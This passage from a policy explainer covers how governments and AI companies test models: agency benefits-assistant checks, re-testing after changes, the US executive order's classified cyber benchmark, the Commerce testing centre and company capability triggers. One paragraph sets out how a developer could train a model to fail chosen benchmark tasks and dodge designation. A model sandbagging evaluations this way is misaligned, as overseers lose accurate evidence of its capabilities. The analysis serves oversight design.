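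Agencies rarely have an official pass mark for such a system. Singapore AISI suggests naming the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, such as revealing another claimant's details, and retesting until they stop. To judge other results, the agency can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving the people the same tools as the AI, so the caseworkers would need the database too.

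### Testing for US agencies

The US government is trying to share some of this work. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to support USAi, a platform where agencies can try and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will contribute methods for testing performance, security and functionality in users' real workflows, guidelines for assessments before deployment, and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

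GSA and NIST also plan checklists that other agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about its current evaluation practices, its scoring or whether it would publish results, so outsiders can't yet judge the quality of the tests. In October, Bracken (2026) reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* that GSA was turning USAi into a paid service and aimed to handle acquisition and testing for the agencies that use it.

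Central testing makes most sense for properties that vary little between agencies, such as resistance to attack. GSA is not well equipped to judge a letter in Spanish about seasonal work, so the labour agency would still have to check its own 72 letters.

The agency also needs the legal right to test. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI platform it was buying, but got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. GSA's new contract clause, which took effect on 19 October, protects federal buyers from such restrictions. It reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and to suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

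An agency with a right to test a system may still fail to measure the important things. Ho and colleagues looked at the Department of Homeland Security's business case for a system that picks out travellers and cargo for inspection. The department reported beating its target on every measure, including uptime and the value of narcotics seized. None of the measures covered accuracy or false positives. One was the number of travellers denied boarding, so a wrongly flagged traveller could have counted towards the target.

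### A tested model moved to a new use

Suppose the benefits assistant works well and the labour agency opens it to claimants directly. The assistant makes an error in 3 percent of its answers. Caseworkers used to catch nine errors in ten, so only 0.3 percent of answers reached claimants with an error. Now 3 percent do, so the harm has increased tenfold although the model and its score are the same.

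This is why evaluators should revisit the scope when the users change, even if the vendor hasn't changed the software. Other changes affect different parts of the earlier evidence.

| Change | Earlier results that usually survive | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Tests of what the model knows | Capabilities that the tool could improve; actions taken without permission |
| New users | Rule-outs that assumed equally skilled users with the same access | Errors, over-reliance and bias among the new users |
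| Fine-tuning | Rule-outs in which evaluators had fine-tuned the model for the same skill | Refusals, and skills close to the new training data |
| New safeguards | Capability tests on a version without safeguards | Whether the safeguards work and whether they block legitimate requests |

The Code adds several events to this list. Its signatories must update their risk report after a material increase in the computing power available for running the model, after a serious incident or near miss with the same or a similar model, or when better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. If a company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

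Repeating the whole evaluation after every change would use up a small budget. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, proposes linking each piece of evidence to the configuration tested and recording the evidence's expiry date and dependencies. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. Suppose the labour agency has tested the assistant's knowledge of benefit rules, the accuracy of its letters, its protection of private data and its resistance to instructions hidden in documents. If the vendor adds a web browser, the agency can keep the results of the knowledge test and repeat the other three tests.

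This only works if the agency hears about the change. GSA's clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. That wording doesn't obviously cover an upgrade that makes the model more capable, though such an upgrade could easily undermine a rule-out. An agency can close the gap by also asking for notice of every new version and tool.

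Some new uses are in fields with hardly any tests to borrow. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluate AI for foreign policy. Seven of those use stand-ins for real foreign policy work, such as the board game Diplomacy or computer games like Civilization. Pozniak and Sania also see a "supply-side bias" in the wider literature, where researchers often start with a model and a suspected failure and then choose tasks that expose it. A foreign ministry that moved a tested model into treaty work would find tests involving war games and territorial disputes, but very little on whether the model notices an ambiguous obligation in a draft.

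The count of 12 is approximate because the screening relied on titles and abstracts, and Pozniak and Sania closely examined only the 1,370 most promising candidates. They also checked 500 records that the screen would have rejected and found none that were relevant. If those 500 were a random sample, up to about 0.6 percent of the rejected records, or roughly 470 papers, could still be relevant. Even then, relevant work would be well under 1 percent of the total. Governments may also run classified evaluations that no survey would find.

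Pozniak and Sania propose starting from the work itself. For each task, evaluators write a card that describes the scenario, names the person responsible for the decision, and lists what evaluators can score directly, what needs an expert and what nobody can settle. For the treaty draft, evaluators could score directly whether the model cites the right clause, ask a lawyer whether it flagged the ambiguities that matter, and leave open whether the treaty will keep the peace. Pozniak and Sania also recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and the two together where possible. This approach takes longer than downloading a benchmark, but a ministry could write a card for one task in a few days.

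### Continuing evaluation and its cost

Ho and colleagues think one-off testing is the wrong basis for governing AI that agencies use. They compare benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits, and find that none can show whether a system caused an improvement, because that requires a control group. Most of them are also done before deployment, so they miss later changes in the data, the users and the model. In their view, US laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policymaking and procurement already give agencies the authority to keep evaluating their systems.

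Their best example is a randomised trial of an AI fact-finding assistant for benefits staff in Colorado. Reviewers liked the tool, and the results were better than historical figures. But when the researchers compared reviewers with and without the tool, they didn't find the time savings they had expected. The trial also suggested that the tool may reduce differences between reviewers' decisions. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey, or on a comparison with the year before, could have bought the tool for the wrong reason. This is only one trial, but the mistake is common.

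Ho and colleagues propose three levels of effort. Agencies would set performance measures for every AI project and report on them annually. Where more is at stake, contracts would require continuing quality checks, with much of the burden on the vendor. Agencies would reserve pilots and randomised trials for the most important systems.

The difficulty is having enough staff. Suppose an agency uses 40 AI systems. Each year it spends one staff-week measuring each system, six more on quality checks for each of ten of them, and 40 on a trial for each of two. That comes to 40 + 60 + 80 = 180 staff-weeks, or about four people working full time. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury, which has more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five full-time evaluation employees for all its work. A central unit at GSA ran more than 120 evaluations for agencies from 2015 onwards, but the unit no longer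 exists.

A legal duty doesn't solve this. In 2024, Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. An older law that required agencies to set goals and report on them led some to choose goals they were sure to meet. An agency that adopts continuing evaluation without the staff to do it will probably produce annual reports that nobody reads.

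Agencies can make some of this work cheaper. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) points out that agencies control who gets a digital tool and when, so they can randomise the order in which staff receive it and use those still waiting as the control group. The guidance also recommends rapid checks during the initial rollout and regular evaluations afterwards, in a plan that still works if the system changes. Abrol and colleagues advise funders not to demand impact studies until they know that the AI behaves as intended, that people use it and that it changes what they know or do. On that advice, an agency would postpone the 40-week trial until the cheaper checks gave some reason to expect a benefit.

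Singapore AISI recommends keeping the initial tests so they can be reused for routine monitoring. The labour agency could check 72 fresh letters a month and investigate if six or more contain errors. If the true error rate stays at 3 percent, this raises a false alarm in about 2 percent of months. If the rate rises to 10 percent, the agency has a 74 percent chance of detecting the rise in the first month and a 93 percent chance within two months. If three caseworkers spend a day each on every batch, the work takes about 36 staff-days a year. The agency still needs a trial to find out whether the assistant improves the service.

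To the objection that evaluation slows adoption, Ho and colleagues reply that it makes vendors compete on proven performance and could spread useful tools faster. This is a prediction, and a vendor waiting a year for a trial would probably dispute it. A staggered rollout answers the objection better because some staff get the tool immediately.

Continuing evaluation seems worthwhile for systems whose ordinary errors affect many people, because those errors depend on users and circumstances that change after the purchase. The case is weaker once tests have ruled out a dangerous capability. Monthly letters won't show whether a model can attack a water company, and a rule-out made in the strongest configuration stays informative until it expires or one of the changes in the table occurs. An official with four evaluators should therefore have them spend most of their time on the few systems that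 decide people's benefits or liberty, and repeat the capability tests only when a rule-out expires or one of those changes occurs.

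## Who sets the trigger, and what is made public

In the water company example, one official set the 10 percent threshold and judged whether the model had reached it. In real schemes, these jobs often belong to different bodies, or to the company that made the model, and outsiders see only some of the results. The trigger in the newest government scheme, in the United States, is secret even from much of the industry.

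### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a trigger and a framework for what happens after it.

The trigger is a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not publicly define that term. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and code-breaking, makes the decision in consultation with White House advisers and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, designates each model, or does both.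 In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, reads it as both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer can help choose. Because these partners get the model before the public does, the public may have to wait more than 30 days.

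The order rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't rely on the order to challenge a designation.

Christopher Koopman, the head of the Abundance Institute, disputes that the scheme is voluntary (Breaking Defense, 2026). He points out that developers choose whether to hand over access, but not whether the NSA labels their models, and that they can't see or contest the benchmark it uses. He is right about released models, because the NSA can test those without anyone's cooperation. But the NSA needs access before it can test an unreleased model, so the developer has more choice than he suggests.

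The choice to volunteer may be narrower in practice, because the government has other powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the government used an export control order and the shutdown lasted 19 days. It also describes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that has seen this happen to itself or a competitor has a strong reason to volunteer.

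### What is known about the finished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House then declined to publish the framework. The President had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself, so policymakers had expected to read it. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the government didn't have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Only companies that take part will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

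Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources briefed on White House meetings held on 4 August. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, which would involve officials from several agencies, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit and log which employees use it. The government also asked companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible.

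That request makes sense, because a result for an early version may not apply to the finished model. But it also means that the government learns about a dangerous capability when the company has already planned the launch. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, described below, are meant to give an earlier warning.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), officials told developers this on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called open source a "vital" part of American AI and said he wanted the world to prefer US open models. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a review before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

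Little has become public since. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in late August the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, which the nonprofit Protect Democracy had criticised, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that nobody outside it knows whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials in other countries who hope to use American results therefore can't count on seeing them.

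On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them down. According to the report, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which VandeHei compares to a secret regulatory regime. The report relies on private conversations and doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so it can't show whether the classified benchmark led to any of these decisions. If the report is right, being tested has larger consequences than the text of the order suggests.

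Six of the companies have separately promised to check themselves, in a voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are mainly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They could give an official useful evidence about a model's conduct, but they don't replace a trigger based on what a model can help a person do.

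### The Commerce Department's testing centre

A second US channel is older and covers more kinds of risk. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI can test these companies' models before release and study them afterwards, including in classified settings. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements. The Congressional Research Service identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as earlier partners and notes that those agreements did not require public transparency about testing.

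The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because of an executive order of 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that for now the two terms mean the same thing. NIST's page on CAISSI lists unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks among the centre's tasks. So in principle the centre could pick up a model that is poor at hacking but knows a great deal about pathogens, which the NSA's benchmark would miss.

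In practice the centre has lost influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6, though it had apparently tested one of the Anthropic models days earlier. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to act on its findings. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

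The centre also publishes less than it did. *CAISI Letter* (2026), released by Senator Budd's office, concerns reports that the centre was ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing research seems too broad. NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, two weeks after the executive order, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring uplift. The halt may therefore apply mainly to American models, whose results an official would most want to see.

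### Triggers that companies set

Companies choose most triggers themselves. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The company sets an alert threshold for each level, at a test score well below it. Reaching the threshold triggers a response plan, because the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

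How far the alert threshold should sit below the critical level depends on how fast scores rise, how often the company tests, and how long protections take to prepare. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60, scores rise by four points a month, the company tests every three months, and protections take two months to prepare. A model could score just under the alert threshold in one test, gain 12 points before the next, then gain eight more while staff prepare the protections. The alert threshold should therefore be no higher than 60 − 4 × (3 + 2) = 40. If progress doubles to eight points a month, the threshold has to fall to 20. Google DeepMind's framework lets staff test more often or adjust the threshold when progress speeds up.

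Google DeepMind used this mechanism when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it responded with more frequent tests and faster work on protections. This is a good use of a test that takes little effort, because the alert came while the company still judged the model safe to release. But the company itself set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result.

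Under its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, starts with preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. If these can't rule out proficiency in a hazardous capability, G42 moves to in-depth tests with more thorough elicitation.

The two rules can treat the same result differently. Suppose the alert threshold is 50 percent and a model answers 45 percent of the questions correctly, gets 25 percent wrong and refuses the rest. The score alone doesn't meet the threshold. Under G42's rule the refusals matter, because nobody has ruled out that the model could answer most of those questions, which would put it well above 50 percent. G42's rule is the better of the two for an official to copy, because it handles a failed or ambiguous test more safely.

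Under its rule, however, G42 presumes that a model is below the danger level if it scores lower on public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that level. This saves a small developer a lot of work, but any error in the outside assessment carries over to G42's, as errors in the assessments of earlier models would have carried over to Anthropic's preliminary assessment.

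Of the three companies, Anthropic had the most exact trigger in its 2025 policy, a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of better elicitation. In February 2026, it replaced this trigger with Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. Regular reports cover models that improve too slowly to have met the fourfold test, but outsiders can no longer point to a number fixed in advance to show that full testing is due.

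| Scheme | Who sets the trigger | Who judges whether a model meets it | What is public | What follows, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Agencies led by the NSA | NSA director | The order, but no threshold, test or list of models | Voluntary government access, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Commerce Department centre's agreements | The centre and each developer, privately | The centre's evaluators | That the agreements exist, and a total count of evaluations | Tests before and after release, with no published deadline |
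| EU presumption of systemic risk | EU legislators | The provider, subject to the Commission | The threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, and duties to evaluate the model and reduce risks |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | The company | The company | The critical levels in outline, and some alerts | A response plan |
| G42's preliminary tests | The company | The company | The rule, in words | In-depth tests |
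| Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced | The company | The company | The numerical trigger | A full assessment, in about a month |

Only the EU's presumption and Anthropic's old policy let an outsider predict from a published number when closer examination would start. The EU's Code of Practice and METR's template leave it to the developer to set the numbers.

A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI gives some idea of how good the company policies are. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Even the leader could therefore have gained about 17 points by copying its competitors, but scoring above 52 percent would have required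 practices that no company in the industry had yet adopted.

The researchers found that almost none of the companies put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capability level at which they would pause development. Without a stated risk tolerance, an outsider can't tell whether an alert threshold is strict or lax. The percentages deserve less weight than these gaps, because they depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. They also reflect only what companies had promised in writing at the time.

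### The dispute over secrecy

Critics of the US scheme mostly accept that the government should review powerful models before release. De Mooy concedes this but objects to how the review works. A developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the government will want to review it.

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government has published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures above which a product needs a licence, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified red-teaming. The critics also want a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. De Mooy also wants a written reason for each decision, a right of appeal to another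 authority, and annual statistics on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what outcome.

The comparison with export control is only partly convincing. A manufacturer chooses its encryption key length and knows it exactly, but a model's hacking ability has to be tested, and the result depends on the evaluators' tools and token limits. The closest equivalent to key length is training compute, which De Mooy also regards as a screen that developers can get around. A published compute threshold would help developers plan, but the trigger would still have to depend mainly on the classified test.

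One argument for keeping tests secret is that they lose their value once developers know them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, the company behind DualChem, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. A trigger based on a widely distributed test could produce false alarms, because harmless models could score highly on questions they have already seen.

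A developer could also game a published test in the other direction, by lowering its model's score. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 100 tasks and a model is designated if it solves at least 30. A company whose model solves 36 could train it to fail seven particular tasks and avoid designation with a score of 29, leaving the model nearly as dangerous as before. If the company knows the threshold and the general type of task but not the tasks themselves, it has to make the model worse at hacking in general, which the government would probably welcome.

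The second defence is that the tests may contain sensitive knowledge. A realistic hacking task may use an unfixed flaw, and a list of the skills that worry the NSA could help an adversary find weaknesses in American networks. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the main purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also concedes that nobody accepts secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars, and that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence.

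Both defences apply much more to the tasks than to the rest of the scheme. Publishing the categories of capability that count, the time limit or the number of models reviewed would not help a developer cheat. It is harder to judge whether to name the designated models. Criminals could use a public list to choose which models to steal or misuse, but companies already publish much of this information. OpenAI, for example, announced in August that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

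Published statistics would also let outsiders notice when a benchmark has become too easy to distinguish between models. If the government reported that it had tested 14 models and designated all 14, readers could suspect this without seeing any of the tasks. Currently, the NSA's benchmark could saturate as ExploitBench did, and nobody outside the process would find out.

A smaller agency can make the same division. In the water company example, the official could publish the 10 percent threshold, the four-week limit and the name of the person who decides, while keeping the 60 test networks private. The operators' engineers could then argue about whether 10 percent is too high, which they are more likely than the agency to know.

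### A verifier separate from the body that sets the standard

The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the NSA director's power to decide both what counts as a covered frontier model and whether a given model is one. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody with the necessary expertise and access is in a position to notice.

The federation's remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services that outside assessors have checked. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy reports that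 about 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published rules for choosing them.

The proposal would make assessors independent of the companies. Their independence from the NSA is less certain, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which pays for several of these centres. An assessor whose contract is up for renewal might hesitate to report that the department's own benchmark doesn't work. The order also allows only 30 days, and a second assessor would use up some of them, although the federation thinks this is manageable.

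The Commerce Department's centre would be an obvious alternative, since it has tested models for longer and sits in another department. But it is probably too small now to do the job, and its informal reporting line to the White House weakens its claim to independence. Britain's AISI shows what a better-funded body can contribute. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their newest models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from the American centre. This comparison isn't conclusive, because a company chooses what to list and the American centre may have passed on its findings privately.

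A separate verifier would matter even more for triggers that companies set. G42's rule depends on someone at the company judging honestly whether preliminary tests have ruled a capability out, and the company saves weeks if they have. An official could ask for the preliminary results and have one outside specialist look for a reason to doubt them, which would take days rather than months.

### What a narrow or voluntary trigger leaves out

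The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways models could escape the US scheme. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

The government hasn't named the participants, so it isn't known whether developers are declining to take part. The criteria are narrow in at least two ways, since the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities and the framework excludes open-weight models. People briefed on the framework also expect it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. That is reasonable if their models really are weaker, but it would miss a small specialised model.

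Testing more models can catch more dangerous ones than improving the test does. Suppose ten models with dangerous hacking skills appear in a year. Five are closed models from companies that take part in testing, one is a closed model from a company that doesn't, and four have open weights. If only the participating companies' models are tested, a benchmark that catches 90 percent of dangerous models will catch 4.5 of the ten on average. Perfecting the benchmark would raise this to five. Applying the imperfect benchmark to the open-weight models as well would raise it to 8.1.

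Some of those open-weight models would come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer them for testing before release. The government can't block their release, but it can test them on the day they appear and warn network operators. The Commerce Department's centre tested GLM-5.2 after its release.

The 30-day limit is a problem mainly for detailed assessments. Five people working full time can just finish a 20-staff-week assessment in 30 days if they have working access from the first day and find nothing unexpected in the transcripts. If the government has only two people available, they will have done less than half the work when the company is free to go ahead. A scoping evaluation of one staff-week fits easily within the limit, but it is sensible to run it on an earlier version of the model and keep the 30 days for whatever it leaves unresolved. The government's request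 for nearly finished models makes this early testing harder.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that the scheme would make government systems a target for thieves, because they would hold sensitive details of the most capable models. It leaves Congress to consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. A legal requirement would deal with developers who decline testing, but it would not broaden a benchmark that covers only hacking or extend a review that ends before the evaluators have finished.
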